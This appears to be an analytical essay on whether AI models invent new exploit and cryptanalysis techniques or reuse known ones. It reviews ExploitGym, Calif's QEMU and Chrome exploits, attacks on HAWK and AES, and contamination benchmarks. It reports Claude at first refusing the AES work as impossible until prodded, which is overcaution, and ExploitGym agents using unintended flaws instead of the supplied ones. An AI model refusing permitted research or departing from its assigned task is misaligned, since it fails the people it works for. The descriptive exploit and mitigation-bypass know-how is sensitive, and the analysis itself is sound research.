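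If Lee is right, this is much better evidence than a new chain of familiar steps. The training data very probably included discussion of the flaw and at least one exploit for it, but not this route, so the idea itself would be absent and not just the wording. Lee knows the flaw and had talked to the person who first exploited it, which makes Lee unusually well placed to judge. But the claim rests on what these two people had come across, and both could have missed a write-up in another language or an exploit that was sold privately and later leaked.

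It is less clear that the route went beyond routine variation. Two specialists had thought of it in conversation, so people who knew the flaw well could come up with it, though these two weren't confident that anyone could make it work. They had the idea first but never published it, so in Boden's terms it was probably new to the model but not historically new. As far as Lee knew, nobody had carried it out before.

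Models may be most likely to depart from published exploits by taking routes that experts find too laborious. An expert who sees a reliable but very laborious route and a quick one that works half the time has good reasons to take the quick one. The laborious route then stays out of the literature, even though experts can imagine it. A model that can do tedious work with little effort has less reason to avoid that route. Carlini and colleagues make a related point about mitigations, some of which protect software mainly by making exploitation tedious.

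This is also one striking case that the researchers chose to discuss, so it doesn't show how often Mythos Preview takes undocumented routes. Lee and Brumley mention other cases in which the model got much more out of a flaw than experienced researchers had expected. The experts underestimated what was possible in those cases, but an exploit can exceed expectations without using a new technique.

### Unintended routes in ExploitGym

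On a much larger benchmark, agents found many solutions that its designers had not intended. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks built from real flaws: 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel. Each task gives the agent a flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent must then run code that it shouldn't be able to run, and prove it by retrieving a secret that is otherwise out of reach.

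An agent can get the secret without using the supplied flaw, so a second AI agent reads the record of each run and judges which flaw the exploit used. In a sample of 58 runs that human experts had also labelled, one judge agreed with the experts on all 58, and another, the one used for Mythos Preview's runs, agreed on 56. In both of its errors, that judge mistook an exploit of a different flaw for a use of the supplied one, so the number of unintended routes may be slightly too low.

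Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in 226 tasks but used the supplied flaw in only 157 of them. GPT-5.5 retrieved it in 210 and used the supplied flaw in 120. Mythos Preview therefore succeeded without the supplied flaw in 69 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 90, although both had been told which flaw to exploit.

Wang and colleagues read some of these runs by hand and found two patterns. Usually the agent came across a more powerful flaw near the one it was studying and switched to it. Less often, it decided that the supplied flaw was useless and searched for another by reading source code or, in a few runs, by fuzzing. The researchers conclude that agents can discover and exploit flaws without prior knowledge of them.

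Some of the agents probably did find new workarounds. But "unintended" describes how a solution relates to the task, not whether anyone had already published it. Suppose an examiner asks a student to get through the slow gate at Northgate station, and the student walks in by a staff door. If the local paper reported last year that the door's lock was broken, the student hasn't discovered anything, even if the examiner hadn't thought of the door.

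Each task uses an old version of a program that contains the supplied flaw, and that version usually has other flaws that people have since found, fixed and written about. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that agents may already know about flaws in older versions, which is one of their reasons for not counting unintended routes as successes. The judges also check for agents that reproduce a known public exploit, so some of the unintended solutions could be copies.

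To find out how many of the unintended solutions were new, someone would have to identify the flaw behind each one and search for it in public records up to the model's training cutoff. The paper's main text does not report this count. Even a flaw missing from those records would most likely be a new instance of a known kind, and the agent could have exploited it with standard techniques.

### Getting past the mitigations

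ExploitGym's main results come from runs with the mitigations switched off. Wang and colleagues then switched the mitigations on and reran each model on the tasks it had solved. Mythos Preview solved 45 of its 157 tasks again, and GPT-5.5 solved 21 of its 120. The five other models in the comparison solved only three tasks between them.

For the successful bypasses they describe, Wang and colleagues mostly cite earlier publications on the same methods, and they call the ways that agents escaped V8's sandbox "known". This matches what Heelan saw in QuickJS. The agents often adapted a published method to a program it was not written for, which takes skill. If models could readily invent new ways around mitigations, one would expect to see them in these bypasses.

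One of the researchers' case studies distinguishes new flaws from new techniques. An automatic testing system reported a flaw in V8 in October 2025, after GPT-5.4's training cutoff. The report included five lines of code that triggered an internal check in the developer version of V8 but caused only a harmless error in the normal version. With several mitigations turned off, GPT-5.4 identified the underlying problem and turned the flaw into a complete exploit. The exploit stopped working when the researchers turned the mitigations back on.

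GPT-5.4 therefore could not have learned this exploit from a write-up of the flaw, unless later material had entered its training data. The model went well beyond the report it started from, but it did not find a way past the mitigations. The exploit is an impressive new instance, but it shows no sign of a new technique.

### Techniques that Calif could not find in print

Calif's *MAD Bugs* (2026), a series in which a security company pairs AI models with human experts, makes a stronger claim. One of its exploits targets QEMU, a program that runs a simulated computer inside a real one. Cloud companies use such programs to keep their customers' software apart. The exploit lets someone who controls the simulated computer run code on the real one.

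The flaw let Claude write to QEMU's memory, but the exploit also needed to read it. Claude found a way to do that by combining three unrelated parts of QEMU. Calif reviewed published QEMU escapes, naming three, and found none that used this method. It calls this, to its knowledge, the first documented case of an AI doing "creative exploit primitive design".

Calif's people chose the target and noticed that UTM, a Mac program that includes QEMU, used an outdated version of it. They asked Claude to look for flaws that QEMU's developers had fixed since then, and also for new ones. Later they told it to investigate turning its ability to write memory into an ability to read it, which any experienced exploit writer would have known was the next step. They didn't tell it how, and Calif says Claude worked that out from the single prompt. Nobody told Claude how to adapt the exploit to other systems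 later, although Calif did tell it when a version crashed.

Someone else had already reported the flaw, and QEMU's developers had released a fix a week before Calif published. Calif can't tell from the transcript whether Claude worked backwards from the fix or found the flaw by reading the code. Either way, the fix would not explain how to read memory.

Calif says nobody had documented this way of joining the parts, which would make the route a new combination. The main weakness is that the comparison covers only three published escapes, a small sample of what people have written about QEMU, and many more exploits have never been published. It is also unclear whether the route is a new technique. By Kettle's test, a technique should work against several different products, but Calif got the exploit to work only against QEMU, on both Mac and Linux. Calif described the later stages of the exploit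 as "fairly textbook".

Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes a project in which people did much more of the thinking. Three people working part-time spent about three months on a chain of five flaws in Chrome, with help from Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Google paid them $117,000 in rewards. The person who found the flaws had almost no background in browser research.

Calif says the researcher's choice of what to show the models was the decisive factor in finding the flaws. The models shortlisted possible flaws, and the researcher discussed each one with them before accepting or rejecting it. Claude and Codex did most of the work of making the exploit reliable, which meant repeatedly adjusting how the browser lays out its memory.

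Claude also contributed an idea that the people lacked. At one stage, the team could read Chrome's memory only as coloured pixels and did not know how to recover the exact data. Claude pointed them to Sterbenz's lemma, a result about when a computer can subtract two numbers without rounding error. The lemma is decades old and certainly in the training data, but seeing that it solved this problem was new.

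At another stage the roles were reversed. Calif left Claude to move the exploit from a test program to the real browser on its own, and Claude tried many strategies without finding a necessary trick. The team then gave it a four-word hint, and it immediately worked out the rest. Claude evidently had the knowledge and skill to carry out the idea but hadn't thought of it. Someone who saw only the finished exploit could easily have credited Claude with all of it.

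Calif also promises a new technique for attacking Chrome's graphics process on Linux, where the mitigations are harder to defeat. Episode I covers an earlier part of the attack, so it does not explain what the technique is or whether a person or a model thought of it.

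## Has a model devised a new method of attack?

Exploit developers often keep their methods private, so it is hard to show that a trick is new. Cryptanalysis, the study of breaking ciphers and digital signatures, has a much better public record. Designers publish their algorithms and invite attacks, and researchers publish the attacks with estimates of how much work each one takes. If a model breaks a well-studied cipher with less work than any published attack, it cannot have copied the whole attack from a paper. Specialists can usually tell which earlier papers the attack draws on. Some attacks can also be tested by running them from start to finish to see whether they recover the secret key.

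The models have very probably learned from the published cryptography literature. According to the workshop talk *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), their training data include all the papers in cryptographers' main preprint archive. If so, a method missing from the published literature is probably missing from the training data too.

A method can be new to the published literature even if someone already knew about it. Differential cryptanalysis, which follows how a small change in a message spreads through a cipher, became public around 1990, but IBM's cipher designers had known about it since 1974 and kept it secret.

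Researchers had used machine learning against ciphers before, usually by training a neural network on samples of encrypted data. In July 2026, Anthropic published two attacks for which Claude Mythos Preview had instead read papers about the algorithms, proposed mathematical ideas and tested them with code.

### A hidden symmetry in HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets people check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. Its designers meant it to withstand attacks by quantum computers, and it was a candidate in a standards contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

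HAWK's security depends on disguising a lattice, which is a regular grid of points, like the corners of the squares on squared paper. Two arrows can describe that grid, one going a square to the right and one going a square up, because combining them reaches every corner. Two long arrows that point in almost the same direction can describe the same grid, but they make it much harder to recognise. HAWK's public key gives the lengths of arrows like these and the angles between them. The secret key gives their positions on the simple grid. Anyone could work out the positions in two dimensions, but even HAWK-256, a small version that the designers published as a challenge, uses 512.

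An automorphism is a symmetry of the lattice, a movement that puts every grid point onto a grid point. A quarter turn of the squared paper around one of its corners is an example. Some symmetries of HAWK's lattice are obvious from its design and don't help an attacker. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) showed in *HAWK* that finding one that isn't obvious would reduce the problem to a lattice with at most half as many dimensions. This would halve the number of bits of security, so an attack that took 2^100 operations would take about 2^50. But they had no practical way to find such a symmetry and wrote that their result did not affect HAWK's security.

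Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK that uses symmetries in the numbers from which HAWK builds its keys, as Straznickas and Weis explain in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. For example, in ordinary algebra, any correct equation between numbers of the form a + b√2, where a and b are whole numbers or fractions, stays correct if you replace every √2 with −√2. HAWK's number system has three swaps that undo themselves when repeated. As far as Straznickas and Weis know, earlier attacks on this kind of problem had used only one of them, complex conjugation. Mythos Preview used another to build, from the public key alone, a second lattice with half as many dimensions as the original. The shortest arrows in this second lattice reveal symmetries of the original.

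The rest of the attack uses published methods. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, devised the algorithm that finds the shortest arrows, but Straznickas and Weis needed a new proof that it works on this lattice. The method of van Gent and Pulles then turns the symmetry into a working key.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) puts the expected work of breaking HAWK-256 at 2^38 operations, about 67 million times fewer than the previous 2^64. Straznickas and Weis give 2^62 for the older attack, and their figures count only one run of the hardest step, but the improvement is very large either way. Their program recovered the signing keys for two HAWK-256 public keys in a few hours each on one large server. HAWK's official software accepted messages signed with the recovered keys.

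The attack is still far from practical against the versions of HAWK meant for actual use. It lowers the estimated number of basic computing steps needed to break HAWK-512 from 2^150 to 2^108, and HAWK-1024 from 2^288 to 2^182. Even so, according to The Hacker News (2026), the HAWK team confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme as a candidate on 29 July, because the obvious repairs, such as doubling the size of its parameters, would have made it uncompetitive.

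The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Several copies of the model worked together, with access to mathematical software and published papers. Anthropic describes the human help as project management, such as advice on tracking ideas and choosing software libraries. Two copies investigated the key idea. One gave up on it too early, but the other made it work and eventually convinced the first.

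If this account is complete, nobody supplied a decisive hint like the one Calif gave Claude for its Chrome exploit. But the published papers contained a very good hint, since anyone who read van Gent and Pulles knew that a suitable symmetry would weaken HAWK and could start looking for one.

### How original was the HAWK attack?

Anthropic presents the two attacks as evidence that Claude can do cryptographic research "at the level of top experts". The cryptographer Matthew Green takes a more measured view. He thinks the attack on HAWK worked because somebody finally applied well-known tools thoroughly.

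HAWK's designers and their colleagues tend towards a similar view. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, van Gent says that, looking back, only one modest step was missing. Ducas thinks that finding the right direction is harder than taking the final step, and that researchers such as van Gent were already heading in that direction. Both say they are impressed by Claude's contribution.

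The missing step probably looks easier now than it did before. The paper by van Gent and Pulles had been public for about a year, and its authors knew better than anyone what to look for. HAWK had also survived two rounds of expert review over two years. But few people specialise in this problem, and HAWK had received much less attention than older schemes. A message quoted in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) shows that NIST thought HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" needed more study.

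Other people were also getting close. Ducas counts three or four earlier attacks that nearly succeeded. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) had described an attack that would be far faster than Anthropic's on large keys, but it depends on four unproved assumptions about numbers. Leiden University also reports that, later the same week, a human reached results similar to Claude's. That suggests a person could have found the step, although anyone who had heard that an attack existed would have had a substantial hint.

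Mythos Preview had to find both the lattice construction and the right swap to use in it, so the attack was more than a routine variation on a known method. Straznickas and Weis compare their lattice with an earlier one built using complex conjugation and find that the earlier one lacks both of the conditions that define theirs. Using complex conjugation in their own construction gives a lattice with 1.5 times as many dimensions, which makes the attack much less effective.

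The attack as a whole is a new combination, and the step that finds the symmetry appears to be a new but narrow technique. By Kettle's test, a technique should work against more than one target. The construction exists in many other number systems, but it does not work against Falcon, a related signature scheme. The attack does not open a new class, because van Gent and Pulles had already pointed out that symmetries could be a weakness. In Boden's terms, the attack is exploratory creativity. The other swaps are standard algebra, and Mythos Preview found a use for one that specialists had overlooked.

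### Seven rounds of AES

The other attack is on a weakened version of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. AES-128 scrambles 16 bytes at a time in ten rounds. Nobody has a practical attack on all ten, so researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin is left. Nasr and Carlini's *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* reports an attack on seven rounds that is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack using the same amount of data.

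The attack belongs to an established family called meet-in-the-middle attacks. The attacker first prepares a huge table of the ways the middle four rounds can behave, then guesses some bytes of the key, uses the guesses to undo the outer rounds, and looks up what remains in the table. A match suggests the guesses were right. A byte has 256 possible values, so each byte the attacker has to guess can multiply the number of lookups by 256.

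In 2010, Orr Dunkelman, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir found a way to avoid guessing one byte on the input side of the table. That byte only changed the order of a set of values, so they compared the sets without regard to order. Patrick Derbez, Pierre-Alain Fouque and Jérémy Jean improved the attack further in 2013, reducing the work to 2^99 encryptions.

Mythos Preview's idea, which it named the Möbius Bridge, removes another guess, this time on the output side. The unknown byte there affects the values through the S-box, a fixed table that AES uses to replace one byte with another. The S-box has a simple algebraic structure, based on taking reciprocals in a number system with 256 elements. Because of this structure, each value d behind the table is related to a value g that the attacker can calculate:

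g = s² · d⁻¹ ⊕ s

Here d⁻¹ is the reciprocal of d, ⊕ is addition in this number system, and s is an unknown byte that is the same for the whole set. The unknown byte therefore multiplies every reciprocal by the same amount, s², and then adds the same amount, s. The Möbius Bridge computes a fingerprint of the set that these two operations do not change, so the attacker can look it up without guessing the byte.

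An example with ordinary numbers shows why this is possible. The gaps between 2, 3 and 7 are 1 and 4, so the second gap is four times the first. Multiply each number by 10 and add 5, and you get 25, 35 and 75. The gaps are now 10 and 40, but the second is still four times the first. The real fingerprint is more complicated because it also has to stay the same when the values are reordered.

Avoiding the guess cuts the number of lookups by a factor of 256. At first, computing the fingerprint took so much work that it cancelled out this reduction, until Mythos Preview found faster ways to do it. The attack now takes as much work as between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 encryptions, depending on how one counts. Nasr and Carlini also timed the main parts of the attack and found them about 360 times faster than in the 2013 attack as published, and about 115 times faster if the older attack also gets the new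 optimisations. The smaller figure better reflects what the Möbius Bridge itself contributes.

### An attack nobody can run

The attack requires 2^105 specially chosen blocks of data, all encrypted with the same key. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), an independent explanation of the result, calculates that transmitting them at a terabyte per second would take roughly 20 trillion years. Mythos Preview did not reduce this requirement in the main version of the attack. Nasr and Carlini acknowledge that the main version is no better than before if an attack is judged by the largest of its data, time and memory requirements. A version that balances all three improves on the earlier record by a factor of about 6.5.

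The researchers therefore had to test the attack in pieces. They ran the whole attack on a miniature version of AES with a 24-bit key and recovered all eight keys they tried. For real seven-round AES, they skipped building the full table and finding a rare pair of suitable messages, because both would take too long. When they supplied the right table entry and message, the attack recovered 50 keys out of 50.

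They also produced a computer-checked proof that wrong guesses would rarely match the table by accident. The proof assumes that wrong guesses produce random-looking values, and it covers a longer fingerprint than the attack stores. The proof and the experiments together are good evidence that the Möbius Bridge works, but the exact speed-up of the complete attack is less certain.

### What is new in the AES attack?

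Nasr and Carlini claim that the fingerprint that removes the extra guess is new, as are the methods for computing it quickly. They credit the rest of the attack to earlier work, including the idea of using a fingerprint to avoid a guess. But the 2010 method only had to ignore the order of the values and could not have removed the byte that the Möbius Bridge removes.

Dunkelman, Keller, Shamir, Derbez and Jean, whose attacks Mythos Preview built on, all commented on an early draft. They would be among the first to recognise an old idea, but commenting on a draft doesn't mean vouching for its originality. Literature searches have overturned other claims that a model's result was new.

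People helped more by pressing Claude to keep trying than by supplying mathematics. Claude at first refused to work on the problem because it thought improving on the known attacks was impossible. After a researcher told it that models need a lot of prompting to try such problems, it rewrote its own set-up to look for original ideas. The researcher then suggested attacking seven rounds and sent another three substantive messages over the next three days, rejecting easier targets and asking for something worth publishing. None of the messages Anthropic quotes contains a mathematical idea. This attack also cost about $100,000 in model usage. Two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

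According to Anthropic's *Mythos Preview’s Chain of Thought in Discovering the AES Möbius Bridge* (2026), the copy of the model that had the idea was instructed to find an entirely new family of attacks, as different from existing ones as differential cryptanalysis was when it appeared. The instructions ruled out five known families, including meet-in-the-middle attacks. The model's idea improved a meet-in-the-middle attack, so it did not meet that standard.

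The instructions also listed nine directions to explore, including families of transformations in which the order matters. Stretching and shifting form such a family, since doubling a number and then adding one gives a different result from adding one and then doubling. This suggestion may have nudged the model towards the Möbius Bridge. Claude had rewritten the set-up, so it may have written the list too, in which case the hint did not come from a person. Readers cannot settle such details from the published account, because Claude rewrote the original record for clarity.

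The Möbius Bridge is best classed as a new technique within an old family. This fits *An improved attack on 7-round AES*, which calls it "a clever incremental result". It has a slightly better claim to originality than the HAWK attack, though it matters much less in practice. A published paper had already described what was missing in HAWK's case, but nobody seems to have suggested in print that the AES attack could avoid this particular guess.

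Anthropic reports an even larger improvement against LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages. Mythos Preview's attack needs fewer than 2^30 encrypted messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic announced the result before publishing the method, so outsiders could not tell whether the attack used a new technique or applied a known one more effectively.

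### Factoring larger numbers

The same distinction applies to RSA, a widely used system whose security depends on how hard it is to split a large number into its prime factors. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, published by the news site PostQuantum.com in September 2026, reported the factoring of two well-known challenge numbers. Anyone can check the factors by multiplying them together, but this check doesn't show how they were found.

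The size of the numbers gives no reason to assume a new method. In 2020, researchers factored RSA-250 with the number field sieve, a method that dates from around 1990. It took about 2,700 core-years, meaning the work that one processor core would do in 2,700 years. For a number N, the sieve's work grows roughly in proportion to

exp(1.923 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3))

This formula suggests that RSA-260 needs about 2.6 times as much work as RSA-250, and that RSA-896, which has 270 decimal digits, needs about seven times as much. (RSA-896 is named after its number of binary digits, and the other two after their number of decimal digits.) RSA-896 would therefore take roughly 19,000 core-years, which is a lot of computing but feasible for a large data centre.

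Both numbers were therefore within reach of a known method used on a larger scale, perhaps with better software. The factors alone are not evidence of a new method. To show that Claude had devised one, someone would have to describe how it differs from the sieve, ideally with evidence that it needs much less work.

### An open question in mathematics

Pure mathematics offers a stronger way to establish that a result is new. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes a recent case. In December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles this problem. The problem concerns operators, which are rules for transforming the points of a space. For example, rotating ordinary space around a vertical axis leaves every point on the axis in place, so the axis is an invariant subspace, a smaller part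 of the space that the operator maps into itself.

Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every operator of a certain well-behaved kind has an invariant subspace other than the whole space and the single point at its centre. The question was still open for Hilbert spaces, which extend length and angle to infinitely many dimensions. Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports that Claude's paper shows the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace. An internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

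A proof checker verifies that each step follows from the ones before it, so the answer is correct if the formal statement matches the original question. If the question was open, nobody had published a correct answer, so the model could not have learned one from published work. This argument resembles the one from zero-days but is stronger. A software flaw can go unreported because nobody looked carefully at the code, but many mathematicians had worked on this problem. If a routine variation on a published argument could have solved it, one of them would probably have found it.

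The checker does not compare the proof with earlier ones, so it can't show whether the methods are new. By the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read had constructed operators without invariant subspaces on other infinite-dimensional spaces. A new counterexample might adapt their constructions, combine them with methods from another field, or use an idea that nobody had published. Specialists have to compare the argument with the literature to find out, and they have to do the same for an attack that recovers a key. Even a correct solution to a famous problem can leave that question unsettled, as the dispute over credit for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows.

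## Do models do worse on flaws disclosed after their training data ends?

Specialists need a long time to compare a single solution with the literature. Testers can check many flaws at once, and more quickly, by comparing a model's success rates on flaws published before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much worse on the later flaws, it may have memorized some of the answers to the earlier ones.

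So far, these date-split tests have not found a consistent drop in performance. One study found the clearest drop, but its researchers attribute it mostly to something other than remembered answers.

### Tests that use only new flaws

Some tests include only flaws disclosed after the models' training data ends. In SCONE-bench, models try to find and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues ran a version with 12 exploits reported after 1 January 2026, the latest training cutoff of any model in the test. Each model had eight attempts at each contract in a simulation. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulated funds, about $15 million more than the next-best model.

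This test has no earlier exploits for comparison, so it cannot measure a drop in performance. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts, which makes a large drop unlikely because it could not have scored above 100% on earlier ones. But a model that could exploit only 78% of such contracts would still have a 5% chance of exploiting all 12, so the test could have missed a moderate drop.

ZeroDayBench similarly scores models on finding and patching 22 new critical flaws, according to Galea Curmi and Wilde. They think such benchmarks only partly solve the contamination problem and acknowledge a similar limit in their own test. The flaws in their test were not public, but the program's source code was, so the models may have learned from that code or from related bugs elsewhere.

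Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, looked for memorised answers more directly. They studied how well models spot false alarms from scanners, programs that flag suspicious code. Their main test used the OWASP Benchmark, a public set of 2,740 small Java programs, so the models could have learned the answers in training. To check, the researchers gave three models only a program's identifier, such as BenchmarkTest00171, and asked whether the program was vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 51.6% of the time, GPT-5 51.0% and DeepSeek Chat 49.8%, about as often as guessing would be. Answering "vulnerable" every time would also score 51.6% on the full set, because that is the share of its programs that are vulnerable.

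This filename-only probe is good evidence that the models had not memorised a list of names and answers. They might still have recognised a program from its code, since the code could prompt recall that the filename alone did not.

The probe also requires names that don't reveal the flaw. Korda and Evron (2026) point out in *OpenAnt* that file names in another public set, the Juliet Test Suite, include the kind of flaw, so a model could identify it from the name without recalling anything from training.

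Xiong and Zhang also tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 50 scanner alerts from five C and C++ projects. They chose versions of the projects with a flaw that the maintainers fixed 10 to 12 months after the model's cutoff. The model identified 21 of the 22 false alarms and wrongly dismissed one of the 28 real problems. Its F1 score, which combines two measures of accuracy, was 95.5%:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

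The model identified 21 of the 22 false alarms (recall), and 21 of the 22 alerts it dismissed were false alarms (precision).

This result shows that the model was good at recognising false alarms, but it doesn't show that the model could find flaws. The dates are also less reassuring than they seem, because they apply to the fixes, while the alerts could be about any part of a project's code, including parts that are years old. Still, the answers were almost certainly new to the model, because two people had labelled the alerts by hand for the study. The model also seems to have worked its answers out rather than remembered them, because its F1 fell to 62.5% when the researchers stopped it from opening other files and to 56.3% when they gave it only one turn.

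### Comparing earlier and later flaws

*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) divides an attack on a website into stages, such as listing the site's possible weaknesses and writing an exploit for one of them. The benchmark contains 208 flaws with CVEs and 83 weaknesses without them, which include weak passwords and faulty settings. The paper compares nine models on two groups of these flaws. For each model, the first group contains the CVEs published before its training cutoff, and the second contains the later CVEs and all 83 weaknesses without CVEs.

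All nine models did better on the first group when they listed weaknesses and worse on it when they wrote exploits. GPT-4o's results are typical:

| Task | CVEs from before the cutoff | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Listing weaknesses (overlap with the experts' list) | 51% | 21% |
| Writing exploits that work | 6% | 55% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that earlier exposure to the flaws had little effect overall. Memory might explain the results for listing weaknesses, but not why the models wrote better exploits for flaws disclosed after their training data ended.

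A simpler explanation for both results is that the groups contain different kinds of weakness. CVEs are easy to look up because they have standard entries in public databases, while people describe other weaknesses in scattered blog posts and forums. But once an attacker knows about a weak password, it is probably easier to exploit than most CVEs. For Claude 3.7, 83 of the 96 weaknesses in the second group have no CVE, so we can learn very little about the effect of dates from this comparison.

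One of the benchmark's websites contains a zero-day with no public description, and none of the nine models identified it. This is a better test of whether a model can find a flaw without a published description, but it covers only one flaw, and all nine models are much older than Mythos Preview.

*JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) asked models whether individual pieces of Java code were vulnerable. It calls a CVE "risky" if it came out before the model's cutoff, because the model may remember it, and "clean" if it came out later. If memory helped, we would expect F1 to be lower on the clean subset than on the whole test.

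| Model | Cutoff | F1, whole test | F1, clean subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | March 2025 | 0.444 | 0.480 |
| CodeLlama-13B | July 2023 | 0.331 | 0.331 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | July 2024 | 0.302 | 0.286 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | June 2024 | 0.296 | 0.323 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | September 2024 | 0.207 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-v2 | June 2024 | 0.152 | 0.213 |
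| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | September 2024 | 0.138 | 0.186 |

Six models did better on the clean subset. The paper's text says that the four strongest models all improved, but its table shows a small fall for DeepSeek-v3. CodeLlama's two scores are the same, probably because the test begins with CVEs from July 2023, the month of CodeLlama's cutoff, so nearly all of the test is clean for that model.

These differences could easily be due to chance, because each model judged only 200 pieces of code. For Claude Sonnet 4, perhaps 80 of those were clean, and most of the 80 would not have been vulnerable. Szolnoki and Antal suggest that the risky subset contains harder flaws. If so, the models could have remembered some of those flaws and still done worse there.

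Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CVE-Factory*, found a more consistent drop: nearly all the models they tested did worse on flaws published after the model's release than on earlier ones. They used LiveCVEBench, a set of 190 tasks they built from recent CVEs and plan to keep updating. In each task, the model has to repair a flaw, starting from a description of the symptoms like one a user might send.

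Luo and colleagues see the drop as a possible sign of contamination, but after reading the transcripts they attribute it mainly to how well the models knew the software. A model that has seen a project's code many times can find the faulty part sooner, even if it has never read about the flaw. Qwen3-Coder made its first successful edit at step 6.4 for the earlier flaws and step 10.3 for the later ones. GPT-5.1-Codex started editing by step 6 on one earlier flaw, but on a later one it explored for 34 steps and ran out of time. Szolnoki and Antal saw something similar with UniXcoder, a small model they trained to detect flaws. Its F1 was 0.446 on a random test set but 0.298 on projects outside its training set.

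LiveCVEBench splits its results by model release date, but developers usually stop collecting most of their training data some months before release. Some of the flaws disclosed before release were therefore probably new to the models too, so remembered fixes are less likely to explain the whole drop.

### Allowing for changes in difficulty

Later flaws may simply be harder. Testers can estimate how much harder by adding a comparison model whose cutoff is before both groups, so that it cannot have learned about any of the flaws. They then subtract its drop from the drop of the model they are testing, a method called difference-in-differences. Here is an example with invented numbers:

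| | Earlier flaws solved | Later flaws solved | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| Comparison model | 22% | 15% | 7 points |

The comparison model loses 7 points although it has no answers to remember, so 7 of the other model's 15 points are presumably due to difficulty. The rest may come from memory:

(40 − 25) − (22 − 15) = 8 points

This calculation relies on four assumptions:

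- The tested model's training data cover the earlier flaws but not the later ones.
- The comparison model's training data cover neither group.
- Both models have the same tools, instructions and number of attempts.
- Without memory, both models would have lost the same number of points.

The last assumption is the hardest to defend. The comparison model's success rate on the later flaws is about 68% (15/22) of its rate on the earlier ones. If greater difficulty lowers every model's success rate by the same proportion, the tested model should solve about 27% of the later flaws. It solves 25%, so memory would explain only about 2 points instead of 8. The problem is worse because the comparison model is usually older and weaker. A model that solves only 1% of the earlier flaws cannot drop by 7 points, however much harder the later ones are.

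The method also needs many flaws. With 100 in each group, the margin of error on those 8 points would be roughly 17 points either way, so the true figure could easily be zero. Reducing the margin to 8 points would take about 440 flaws in each group.

None of these studies reports such a calculation. PentestEval includes models with suitable cutoffs but too few flaws. With Qwen-Plus as the model under test and GPT-4o as the comparison, the earlier group would have 42 CVEs and the later group 11.

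### When the dates mislead

A date split also fails if testers put flaws in the wrong group, which can easily happen because training cutoffs are often vague. For three of PentestEval's nine models, the cutoff date comes from a third-party website. If a model's real cutoff is later than the stated one, it may have seen some of the supposedly new flaws in training, which would make any drop in performance look smaller. Testers can reduce this risk by leaving a gap of several months after the stated cutoff, as Xiong and Zhang did.

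The stated cutoff may also apply only to pretraining, while later fine-tuning uses newer material. A pretraining cutoff also doesn't show whether fine-tuning included practice at repairing flaws, which can raise scores considerably. When Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on Claude Opus 4.5's attempts to repair about 1,000 other flaws, its score on LiveCVEBench rose from 5.3% to 35.8%.

If a model can search the web during the test, its training cutoff hardly matters. PentestEval's models wrote queries for a live search service when they listed weaknesses, so they could find CVEs disclosed after their cutoffs. Web access does not always help. Xiong and Zhang ran one model on 50 harmless OWASP programs, and it recognised 43 as false alarms without a web browser and 41 with one. Web access would probably help more with a CVE that has a published exploit.

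Flaws can also become public before they get a CVE. The maintainers of an open-source program may publish a fix weeks earlier, and anyone who reads the fix can see what was wrong. Szolnoki and Antal date flaws by when the CVE came out, so they could count a flaw as absent from the training data even if the model had learned from the fix. Xiong and Zhang use the date of the fix, which is safer, although a public bug report may be even earlier.

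New flaws that closely resemble old ones are probably the hardest problem to correct for. The FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found became public in 2026, so it would count as new for any model with a 2025 cutoff, even though a near-copy had been public since 2007. Szolnoki and Antal removed pieces of code with very similar text, but this made no practical difference to their test. Such a filter would also miss flaws that share an idea but not its wording, as Spiesberger and colleagues found with programming exercises.

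Most of these errors make a drop look smaller. A test that finds no drop is therefore weaker evidence against memory than it seems.

### Measuring the effect of exposure

Korda and Evron cite a study in which models passed up to 4.9 times as many programming tests on leaked problems as on others. But leaked problems may also be easier or more popular, so the ratio does not show how much the leak helped. Singh (2026) avoided this in *LeakScale* by controlling which answers each model saw.

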